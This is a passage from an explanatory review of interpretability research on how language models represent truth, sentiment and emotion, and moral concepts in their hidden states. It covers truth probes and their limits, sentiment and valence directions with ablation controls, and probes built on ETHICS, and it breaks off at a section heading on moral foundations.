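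The training did not make the claim about baking cakes true, so a representation of truth itself should still have marked the claim as false, whereas a representation of what the model had learned should have changed. For plausible claims, the representation usually did change.

Sutradhar and Roger found a similar split with a different method in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026). Their "Jacobian lens" translates a hidden state from the middle of a model into the words it points towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while versions of Qwen3 8B processed answers that relied on a false fact. In the original model, these words came up far more than when the prompt contained no fact. In a model trained on documents about the same false fact, they came up about as rarely as for true facts. The trained model still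 flagged other falsehoods, so it hadn't lost the general ability to register them.

Both experiments suggest that the direction tracks what the model treats as true, rather than truth itself. But a model can treat the same claim as true in one task and false in another. After learning the inverse cube law, Llama used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked for a critique of a text that contained it.

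### Can a probe correct the model's mistakes?

If hidden states tracked truth better than a model's answers do, a probe could catch many of the model's errors. Burns and colleagues found that UnifiedQA's hidden states still contained information about the right answers after misleading examples had made its output worse. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested for the same effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions. For each of fifty questions, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the correct one, then averaged the differences to get a single direction. On new questions, they chose the answer furthest along this direction and compared the results with choosing the answer the model considered most probable.

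On a set of school science questions, the direction raised accuracy from 44.4% to 66.5% in Gemma 2 2B and from 35.0% to 44.7% in Llama 3.2 1B. Accuracy rose more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, from 28.7–39.5% to 72.1–81.2% across five models.

The comparison makes the direction look better than it is, especially on TruthfulQA. An answer's probability depends on how likely its wording is, so a popular falsehood can easily get a higher probability than an unfamiliar truth. The direction was also derived from fifty labelled examples, so it could reflect the style of the dataset's correct answers. A direction taken from the science questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, as one would expect if each direction captured something particular to its own dataset.

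The study also shows that a very consistent direction can represent the wrong thing. Armstrong and colleagues tested the average shift from a bare question to the question with its correct answer. This shift was more consistent across questions than their main direction, but using it to pick answers in Gemma gave the right one only 27.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Adding a wrong answer causes much the same shift, so this direction mostly reflects whether an answer is present.

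When the team used their main direction to judge individual answers as right or wrong, the AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 when they used the answer's probability. Comparisons with stronger baselines have found smaller gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUROC for spotting wrong multiple-choice answers by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were 0.004 or less, but the baseline was already close to perfect.

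*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares how well hidden states and simple features of the prompt, such as a question's topic and rough difficulty, predict whether a model will answer correctly. The hidden states did only 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest baseline, and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. Both differences were within the noise. The paper suggests this is because whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, and the model need not represent the relation between the two. Its hidden states must, however, contain its decision to refuse a question, because the model makes that decision.

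The cake experiment illustrates that once a model has thoroughly learned a falsehood, its hidden states need not mark it as false. A probe can help when the output departs from what the model has learned, as it did in UnifiedQA, but it can't supply facts that the model lacks.

### The influence of the surrounding text

A model's internal representation of what is true can also change within a single prompt. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) placed premises before a statement and measured how much the premises changed a truth probe's output. For example, the premise that December falls in winter in New York supports the statement that days there are shortest in December. Each premise came with a comment that it was correct or incorrect.

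The researchers also replaced the premises with unrelated statements, or with strings of random characters, neither of which should affect whether the statement is true. If p(h) is the probe's probability for the statement alone, their error score was

error = |p(h after irrelevant text) − p(h)| / |p(h after a relevant premise) − p(h)|

For example, if a relevant premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and random characters lower it to 0.35, the error is 0.15/0.3, or 0.5. An ideal probe would score 0.

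In Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression probe trained on statements without premises responded to evidence. It gave statements an average probability of 0.78 when affirmed premises supported them and 0.24 when the premises contradicted them. But its error scores were 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises, which means random characters moved the probe about as much as evidence did. Training a probe on examples that included premises reduced these errors to 0.52 and 0.58, so the original probe accounted for some of the error but not all of it. Llama 2 13B did not do consistently better than the smaller model.

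The chat version of OLMo 7B also responded more than the base version to whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect. This is closer to taking the text at face value than to judging the premise only from the model's own knowledge. A probe for fixed facts about the world shouldn't be affected by such comments, but following them makes sense if the task is to work out what is true in the situation the text describes.

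Schouten and colleagues also moved the hidden states of affirmed premises towards "false" in Llama 2 13B. The probabilities of statements that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, while the probabilities of statements that contradicted the premises rose. This suggests that the model uses something along the direction to carry information from one sentence to the next, although they measured the effect with the same probe direction, not in the text the model produced.

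### Typos, translation and unusual word order

Changing a sentence's wording without changing its meaning leaves its truth alone but makes it look less like the training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took statements and questions with answers from four datasets and added typos or stray punctuation, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar the results were by perplexity:

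perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Less predictable text has a higher value.

The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, which is important because an old probe can fail on new wording even if the model still separates true from false along a different direction. If a newly trained probe also fails, the hidden states have probably lost some of that separation.

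For simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes, non-linear probes and a method that asked the model directly all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three got worse as perplexity rose, and asking directly got worse fastest. The decline appeared across ten models and was about as steep on questions the model normally answered correctly as on the full set, so missing knowledge does not fully explain it. Translation reduced performance more than its effect on perplexity would predict. Negation barely reduced it, which supports the view that the early failures on "not" came from the trained probes rather than from missing information in the hidden states.

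Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data to determine whether a statement is true. That could mean that the hidden states register resemblance itself, in which case typos would remove the advantage that true statements had over false ones. It could also mean that a model has to recognise what a statement says before it can assess it, and that typos make recognition harder, as dim light makes an eye chart harder to read. In that case, the effect of typos wouldn't show that the hidden states register resemblance.

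Both explanations predict the decline, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Marks and Tegmark's control for text probability supports the second explanation. Some of the alterations are also harsh tests, since a typo in a city's name can make it hard for anyone to tell which city is meant, and machine translation can introduce mistakes. Still, sentences with the same meaning should be classified in much the same way, and the results show that familiar wording affects the classification more than it should.

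### Invented cities and fictional ones

Most truth probes can only classify a statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Researchers can check on a map that this is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for either answer. A probe trained with the label "false" may therefore learn to reflect what the researchers know instead of what the model has learned.

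One study tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. It also included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". These were labelled "neither", since a model should have no support for the statement or its negation.

Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even with a calibration step that let them abstain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method trains three linear probes, each separating one class from the other two, and combines their scores. It also examines every token rather than only the last. This method transferred best between subjects. Steering along its "true" direction changed the probability of correct words relative to random ones, with a standardised effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for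 a difference of means and 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction.

The three-way probes succeeded, which shows that the hidden states contain a signal that distinguishes the invented statements from the true and false ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside the models, because the "true" and "false" directions were far from opposite. This conclusion is weaker, since adding a third class can by itself keep the two directions from being opposite.

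Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, −3). True and false are exact opposites here, but the difference of means between one class and the other two gives the direction (1.5, 1.5) for true statements and (−1.5, 1.5) for false ones. These directions are at right angles because each also has to separate its class from the invented statements. The actual probes used a different fitting procedure, but they too had to separate one class from the other two.

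The third signal might also have little to do with truth. A probe could pick out the invented statements just by detecting unfamiliar names, such as "Staakess" and "Marbate". Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore added statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". These statements aren't about real cities either, but the names are familiar.

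The hidden states for invented statements were fairly close to those for factual statements, while those for fictional statements were further away. If models grouped statements by whether they describe the real world, the invented and fictional ones should have been close together. Whether a statement comes from a story seems to affect its representation more than whether the place or medicine it mentions is real.

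Dies and colleagues then tested how easily a probe's boundary moved. They first trained probes to separate true statements from everything else, and then retrained them with either the invented or the fictional statements relabelled as true. As a control, they did the same with random vectors. They counted how many genuinely true test statements the first probe accepted and the retrained one rejected:

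| Subject | Invented relabelled | Fictional relabelled | Random vectors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Word meanings | 32.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

Dies and colleagues call these losses retractions of belief, but the model stayed the same and only the probe's labels changed. The numbers of statements also differed. The full word-meanings dataset had 3,500 invented statements, 2,448 fictional ones and 2,469 true ones, so the relabelled invented statements outnumbered the true ones. These unequal numbers can't fully explain the results, since the medical set had 1,000 invented statements and 804 fictional ones, a much smaller difference than the one in the results.

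The team also tested the models' answers by putting 100 invented or fictional statements in the prompt. The models initially accepted about 61% of the true city statements, but this fell to 31% after the invented statements and 47% after the fictional ones. The unfamiliar, invented statements changed the models' answers more than the familiar, fictional ones did, though both had a large effect.

### When would a hidden state count as a belief?

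Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- Accuracy: it should usually be right where the model has had a good chance to learn the facts.
- Coherence: it should respect logic, work for combinations of sentences and give the same verdict on different wordings of the same claim.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work across subjects.
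- Use: the model should draw on it, in the way one draws on a belief, to produce its output.

All four standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein chose them partly for practical reasons. They require accuracy instead of reasonableness, for example, because accuracy is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models succeed. No standard is enough on its own. A probe can be accurate on a dataset by detecting what most people believe. It can also be coherent if the statements it labels true are consistent with each other but describe some other possible world.

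Truth probes do well on accuracy for short, settled facts. A falsehood the model has learned from thousands of documents does not count against them, because beliefs can be false. They do less well on coherence. Bürger and colleagues' general direction worked on statements containing "not", "and" and "or", but rewording weakens the separation between true and false statements, and irrelevant text changes the probes' outputs.

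The directions are also only partly uniform. They transfer between many kinds of literal truth, but often not to sycophantic answers, and Armstrong and colleagues' directions did not carry over from science questions to misconceptions. Evidence that models use the directions has improved, since several teams have changed a model's output or its later hidden states by steering along them. But the evidence remains mixed, because steering along Ying and colleagues' most general direction slightly lowered the probability of correct answers to factual questions.

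Schouten and colleagues conclude that current probes don't justify attributing beliefs to language models. By Herrmann and Levinstein's graded standards, that conclusion seems right in general but too strict for simple cases. For a short factual statement in a familiar format, "what the model takes to be true" is a reasonable description of what a good probe detects. The description becomes doubtful when the wording is odd or the prompt contains distractions.

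### A sentence that every truth probe gets wrong

Better training data might fix many of these problems, but Jansma argues in *Truth is not a direction* that one would remain even in an otherwise perfect probe. The argument adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed in the 1930s that no consistent formal language able to express basic arithmetic can define a predicate that applies to exactly its own true sentences.

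Let t be a particular probe on a particular model, with a threshold that turns every score into TRUE or FALSE. Now give it this sentence, D:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

D is true if and only if the probe's output for it, t(D), is FALSE. If the probe outputs TRUE, then D is false and the probe is wrong. If the probe outputs FALSE, then D is true and the probe is still wrong. A perfect probe would need t(D) = TRUE if and only if D is true, and no output can satisfy both conditions.

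D resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", which some philosophers dismiss as meaningless. D is harder to dismiss because anyone could check it by running the model and looking at the score. A real probe would misclassify D, but D would still be an ordinary truth or falsehood. A contradiction arises only if we assume that the probe never makes mistakes.

A second probe could classify D correctly, since D is about the first one. But there would be a sentence like D about the second probe, and about any further probe or combination of probes. Tarski's own solution was similar, in that he defined truth for one language in a richer language. His theorem rules out only a complete definition of truth within the same language, so it doesn't show that truth is beyond mathematics.

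The argument doesn't depend on the probe being linear. It also applies to a large neural network, or to a committee with a fixed voting rule, as long as English can describe the test and the test produces a result for every English sentence. It is therefore not evidence against a truth direction in particular.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps with the simplest case. If "This sentence is not true" is true to degree v, and the negation of a claim with degree v has degree 1 − v, then v = 1 − v, so the sentence can consistently score 0.5. But Jansma points out that "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" brings the problem back. A score below 0.5 would make the sentence plainly true, so it should score 1, while a score of 0.5 or more would make it plainly false, so it should score 0. A probe could avoid this contradiction only if the language excluded such all-or-nothing statements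 about scores.

Adding a third label, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do, doesn't make a probe complete either. If the probe labels the sentence "The probe does not label this sentence true" as "neither", the sentence is true and the probe has missed it. Still, a third label is useful in practice, because missing a truth is often better than labelling a falsehood true.

Jansma also tried such sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5 4B, made from 120 labelled examples. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 other sentences and correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so it worked on some self-referential sentences. Its scores for sentences like D were scattered. The test only illustrates the argument, which doesn't depend on the scores.

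The guaranteed errors concern sentences about the probe itself. A probe might still be right about every city, medicine and cake, and Jansma expects truth probes to remain useful for understanding models and detecting bad behaviour. Mathematicians have likewise kept proving theorems since learning that no single procedure can decide them all. But the argument does show that a score computed from a model's hidden states can't be the same thing as truth for every sentence of English. Errors caused by distracting text or an unfamiliar translation are a much bigger practical concern, and no theorem shows that they are unavoidable.

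## Is sentiment a single direction?

Sentiment is an easier case than truth, and it was one of the first abstract properties that researchers located inside a language model.

### From one neuron to one direction

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model trained on product reviews had a "sentiment neuron", a single number in its hidden state that indicated whether a review was positive or negative. A single number is a simple case of a direction, with a weight of 1 on that number and 0 on all the others. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much a sentiment classifier depended on the neuron. Removing it made little difference and could even help, and 100 neurons chosen at random worked better than the sentiment neuron. Sentiment was easy to read from that neuron, but the same information was available in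 others.

Later work looked for directions spread over many numbers. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*. They filled a short film-review template with positive or negative words, ran the results through the models, and derived a sentiment direction in five ways, including a difference of means and logistic regression. The five methods largely agreed: in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between their directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. A direction found from 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives also gave sensible scores to the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

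The direction responded to context as well as individual words. In phrases such as "You never fail", the hidden state for "fail" started on the negative side and moved to the positive side as the model processed the sentence. This happened in 78 to 100% of 27 examples, depending on the method used to find the direction.

To test whether Pythia 2.8B used the direction, Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the direction from every token at every layer, accuracy fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

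Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model had apparently stored the sentiment of the preceding words there for later use. In a related test on short stories about people's likes and dislikes, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each opinion. As this text got longer, the full stop after the opinion came to affect the model's answer more than the opinion did.

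They still doubted that they had found a universal sentiment direction. It might only be what several more specific directions have in common. They also pointed out that there is no clear difference between having one sentiment direction with two ends and having separate directions for positive and negative. They had found another direction, x, for whether a word is emotionally charged at all. If y is the sentiment direction, positive and negative sentiment can be written as

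p = x + y

n = x − y

so a model with directions for charge and sentiment also has directions for positive and negative, and vice versa. Suppose x and y are at right angles, and a review contains equal amounts of praise and blame. The two add up to p + n = 2x, which scores zero for sentiment, just like a neutral text. Only the charge direction tells the two apart. A single sentiment score therefore loses the difference between mixed feelings and none.

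### 171 emotions in Claude

Sentiment is a coarse summary of emotion, since anger and grief are both negative. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied 171 emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the hidden states within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged over all the stories for that emotion. To get one vector per emotion, they subtracted the average across emotions and removed the main directions along which hidden states varied in emotionally neutral text, since these had nothing to do with emotion.

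The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the score for "terrified" in the later layers.

In a principal component analysis of Claude's emotion vectors, the first component accounted for 26% of the variation and roughly followed valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is. The second accounted for 15% and roughly followed arousal, which is how intense it is. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of human ratings, the components correlated with people's ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Psychologists often treat valence and arousal as the two main dimensions of emotion, but together the two components covered only 41% of the variation, so most of the differences between the vectors lie along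 other directions.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this arrangement particularly surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model might produce a similar structure from the same stories, or even from the emotion words alone, and they treated the result as a check that their method worked. If they are right, we learn little about Claude specifically from the arrangement, and evidence that Claude uses the vectors has to come from interventions.

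To study Claude's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Ratings tended to be higher for activities that scored higher on the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that scored higher on "hostile" (−0.74). The researchers then added a vector to the hidden states for half of the activities while Claude chose. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector closely followed its original correlation with Claude's preferences (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors influence Claude's choices, though Sofroniew and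 colleagues stress that it does not imply Claude feels anything.

Negation took several layers to have its full effect, as it did for truth. In the early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar scores at the emotion word. By the late layers, the score for the negated version had dropped to almost zero but had not become strongly negative. This makes sense for a specific emotion, because someone who isn't sad isn't necessarily happy.

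### A valence axis from nine emotions

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a valence direction without telling the method which texts were positive. The recipe has four steps:

1. Write about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral.
2. Run each paragraph through the model and take the hidden state at its last token.
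3. Average the hidden states within each category, which gives nine points called centroids.
4. Subtract the average of the nine centroids from each, and find the direction along which they are most spread out.

An example with three centroids shows why this can work. Suppose joy lies at (3, 1), sadness at (−3, 1) and neutral at (0, −2). Their average is (0, 0). The squares of the first coordinates add up to 18 and those of the second to 6, so the centroids are most spread out horizontally. The horizontal direction corresponds to valence, because it runs from sadness at −3 through neutral at 0 to joy at 3. The vertical direction separates both emotions from neutral, so it is closer to intensity. The method doesn't determine which end of the valence axis is positive, so someone has to decide that afterwards.

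In Llama 3 8B, the axis reached an AUROC of 0.772 on film reviews it had not been fitted to. Radwan compares this with 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled reviews, but that is a low score for a trained probe. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.959 for a probe on the full hidden states of a much smaller model. The axis contains a good deal of information about sentiment, but probably a smaller share of the sentiment information in the model than Radwan's comparison suggests.

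Radwan calls the axis "label-free", which is also a little generous. The nine categories include four pleasant emotions, four unpleasant ones and a neutral one, so valence had a good chance of being the largest difference between them. Radwan also chose the layer by checking which one worked best on labelled reviews. Still, the method needed far fewer labels than ordinary training, and it depended on the content of the paragraphs. When only the nine emotion words were used instead, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

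### Images, sounds and brain recordings

Radwan applied the recipe to models that process images and sounds, replacing the paragraphs with pictures or audio clips. The image axis correlated at 0.636 with people's ratings of how pleasant the images were, while random directions never exceeded 0.112. The sound axis reached an average AUROC of 0.906 on categories of everyday sounds.

The recipe failed on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, taken from 123 people watching emotional videos. Joy and fear ended up at the same end of the axis, with scores of 0.71 and 0.69, so the axis seemed to reflect intensity. In the three-centroid example, joy and sadness would also end up together if joy were at (1, 2), sadness at (−1, 2) and neutral at (0, −4), because the largest spread would then be vertical. The EEG axis had an AUROC of only 0.512 for valence, so Radwan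 used labels to fit a direction that separated positive from negative recordings, which reached 0.720 on people left out of the fitting.

Radwan also reports that a single classifier trained on text can detect sentiment in all the other media. Its AUROC was 0.961 on images, 0.764 on sounds and 0.828 on brain recordings. These scores measure how well each medium's own axis works, and would be the same if the classifier had learned nothing from text. AUROC depends only on how the examples are ranked, and the classifier just multiplies each valence score by a positive slope and adds an intercept, which can't change the ranking. So classifiers trained on sounds or brain recordings got the same 0.961 on images.

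*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The team ran written descriptions of 28 of the videos through Qwen3 4B and scored them on its valence axis. They then used viewers' brain recordings to predict each video's score, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the real scores. The strongest single signal depended on nine videos meant to evoke anger, amusement or tenderness. The correlation was 0.87 for those nine and −0.02 for the other 19. The strongest signals also came from the back of the head, which the researchers attribute to visual processing. The match could therefore depend heavily on visual differences between angry and warm videos.

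The best evidence for a link between media comes from models that handle text and images in a single space. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from stories and from pictures in three such models. The text and image vectors for the same emotion were far from identical, with a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet adding a text vector to the hidden states for a photograph of a face made the model more likely to identify that emotion in the face, and the effect was about as large as with an image vector. In these models, something learned from text therefore carries over to images.

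### What is left after the direction is removed?

If a model stored all its information about sentiment along one direction, removing that direction should leave a probe unable to detect sentiment. Two tests from the work on the valence axis seem to give opposite answers.

Radwan trained a linear classifier on a model's normal hidden states and then kept its weights fixed. With the valence axis removed from every token at every layer, the classifier became much less accurate on film reviews:

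| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | Average loss for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.96% | 82.45% | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% | 15.8 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.61% | 50.46% | 37.2 | 0.08 |

Radwan and colleagues instead trained a new classifier after removing the axis. In Qwen3 4B, its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.909 before the removal. The two tests used different models and measures, so the sizes of the losses are not directly comparable. Testing a fixed classifier shows how much that classifier depends on the axis, while training a new one shows how much information about sentiment a linear probe can still find without it.

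Suppose positive reviews lie at (2, 1) and negative ones at (−2, −1), and a probe reads only the first number. Setting that number to zero moves the reviews to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe now scores both at zero and can't tell them apart, but a new probe that reads the second number separates them perfectly. Sentiment was stored redundantly, because either number was enough to recover it. The near-perfect recovery in Qwen3 4B suggests that the model also stores sentiment redundantly. Redundancy also fits what Donnelly and Roegiest found when they removed the sentiment neuron.

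The fixed test can also exaggerate the damage. Removing the axis may shift every review's score in the same direction, past a threshold set for the unaltered model. Accuracy can then fall to about 50% even if positive reviews still score higher than negative ones. Retraining avoids this problem because it sets a new threshold.

Neither of these classifiers is part of the model. Tigges and colleagues used the model's own answers, so their result is better evidence that a model relies on a sentiment direction. But the model's later layers were also fixed, so they could not learn to use whatever other information remained.

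A retrained probe may also succeed because the removed direction was not the best one to remove, rather than because the information is redundant. In the example, removing the difference of means, (4, 2), instead of the first number would have put both groups at (0, 0), leaving no information. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows a similar contrast for whether an answer is correct. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, removing one direction chosen to erase as much as possible lowered the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.479. Fitting a probe and removing its direction 32 times still left it at 0.73. The valence axis came from emotional stories, not from a search for the most damaging direction. The retrained probe therefore shows that the axis doesn't contain all the sentiment information, but not how many directions would be needed to contain it.

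### What else changes with sentiment

Some of the sentiment representation outside a shared direction depends on how people express the sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to describe 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time. Each event was described in four tones and for four audiences, from specialists to children, always in two versions, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome. For each pair, they subtracted the hidden state of the negative version from that of the positive one.

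For each kind of variation (tone or audience), the average of these differences over many events was nearly parallel to a shared sentiment direction, with median cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. But for a typical single pair, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. The averages aligned more closely because averaging cancelled out most of what was particular to each pair.

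Some of the remainder presumably comes from differences in wording between the two versions. But after removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify a text's tone and audience from the remainder more often than with shuffled labels. Adding the part associated with a tone to Llama's hidden states also changed the tone of its writing. Judges said the steered text matched the intended tone better in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the intended sentiment. Formal and casual text therefore share a sentiment direction, but the full difference between positive and negative text isn't the same for both.

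### A fairer comparison with random directions

Radwan's ablation also needed a better control. The random directions had the same length as the valence axis, but length cancels out of the formula for ablation. The size of the change depends on how much of the hidden state lies along the removed direction, which is usually very little for a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Removing a random direction is therefore a much smaller change than removing the valence axis, and is unlikely to do much damage.

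In November 2026, Khan and colleagues tested two small Qwen 2.5 models with controls that took this into account. They derived directions for eight emotions from labelled online comments and removed the space spanned by all eight at a single layer. This lowered accuracy at classifying the sentiment of tweets by 9.3 points in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 9.7 points in the 3-billion-parameter one. Removing random spaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it by only 0.8 and 0.5 points. But removing the emotion space changed 4.7% and 8.1% of the squared length of the hidden states, while removing random spaces changed less than 1%.

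The researchers then removed only part of the emotion component, to match the size of the change made with the random spaces. The extra loss compared with the random spaces shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points on tweets. On film reviews it was under 0.7 points for both models and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Emotion directions may still be important despite these small effects. The squared length of a change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so matching the size of the random changes meant removing only about 41% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. On tweets, at least, a change along the emotion directions did more harm than a random change of the same size. But most of the large gap in the original comparison came from how much the researchers had removed. The same may be true of Radwan's ablation,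 and of the one by Tigges and colleagues, which also used random directions as a control.

### Why valence suits a line

A direction gives every text a position on a line. Like valence, a line has an order, a middle and two opposite ends. A lukewarm review belongs between a glowing one and a scathing one, and a change of sign can represent reversing an opinion.

Unordered categories don't fit well on a line. Three categories that are all equally different from one another form an equilateral triangle, which takes two dimensions, and four such categories need three. When Radwan applied the nine-centroid recipe to 500 categorical concepts, it did no better than random directions, with an AUROC of 0.49 for both. This is partly a limitation of the recipe, which finds the widest spread among a set of centroids. A difference of means can still give a direction for belonging to one category, but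 the other end of that direction only means "everything else".

The recipe did much better on other concepts with two poles. Radwan and colleagues tried it on 20 of them, including urgency and sarcasm, and 17 of the resulting axes reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new stories. But the axes were not very specific. An axis made for one concept separated the two poles of another with an average AUROC of 0.83, when either end of the axis could count as positive.

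The recipe can also fail for a property that has two poles. It largely failed to find arousal, which runs from calm to intense, in text. The resulting axis had a correlation of at most 0.18 with people's ratings of words for arousal, compared with 0.70 for valence. Sofroniew and colleagues did find an arousal axis in Claude, but it was less prominent than the valence axis and matched human ratings less closely. Valence is an especially easy case because it is graded, has two opposite poles and is often the biggest difference between emotional texts. Moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty are not two ends of a scale, so there is less reason to expect a single direction to represent them.

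## How are ethical concepts represented?

Most recent studies of how language models represent ethics use categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed. According to the theory, people's moral judgements draw on several innate concerns, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Care, fairness and liberty are called "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are called "binding" foundations because they hold communities together.

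All of this describes people's moral judgements without establishing whether they are correct. The theory can predict that someone who values loyalty will condemn burning a flag, without implying that burning a flag is wrong. Some psychologists also dispute the theory's description of moral judgements. According to a rival account, the theory of dyadic morality, these judgements are based largely on perceived harm.

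### A moral direction in BERT

Researchers first looked for a single direction from wrong to right. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier Google model trained to fill in missing words. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and used BERT to turn each question into a vector. The direction along which these vectors varied most accounted for 26% of the variation and ran roughly from bad actions to good ones.

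The researchers then asked 29 students and 234 online participants yes-no questions about a wider range of actions. BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online participants' at 0.79. But when the researchers started from random verbs instead of clearly good, neutral and bad ones, the correlation was moderate at best and sometimes absent.

In the examples below, 1 means that everyone answered yes and −1 that everyone answered no. BERT's scores are scaled so that "killing people" gets −1.

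| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

BERT's direction did more than react to the word "killing". But the two groups of people disagreed sharply about meat and guns, so how well the direction matches "human judgement" depends on which people it is compared with.

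### Probes built on ETHICS

Schramowski and colleagues also used part of ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and others released in 2020. It has five parts, on deontology (rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. The commonsense part contains pairs of actions, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. Using BERT's direction, they picked the more acceptable action in 84% of 966 pairs.

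In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained a linear probe on each of the five parts in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Deontology probes partly worked on virtue, but commonsense probes were close to chance on justice. The researchers argued that if the models had only a single good-bad dimension, a probe trained on one part should work about equally well on all the others.

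This is weaker evidence against a single dimension than it looks, because the parts of ETHICS contain different kinds of question. For example, the utilitarian task is to choose the better of two scenarios, while the virtue task is to judge whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour. A probe could fail to transfer just because "yes" means something different in the new task. Xu and colleagues also found in later checks that their probes partly relied on surface features of the question templates.

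### Six probes for six foundations

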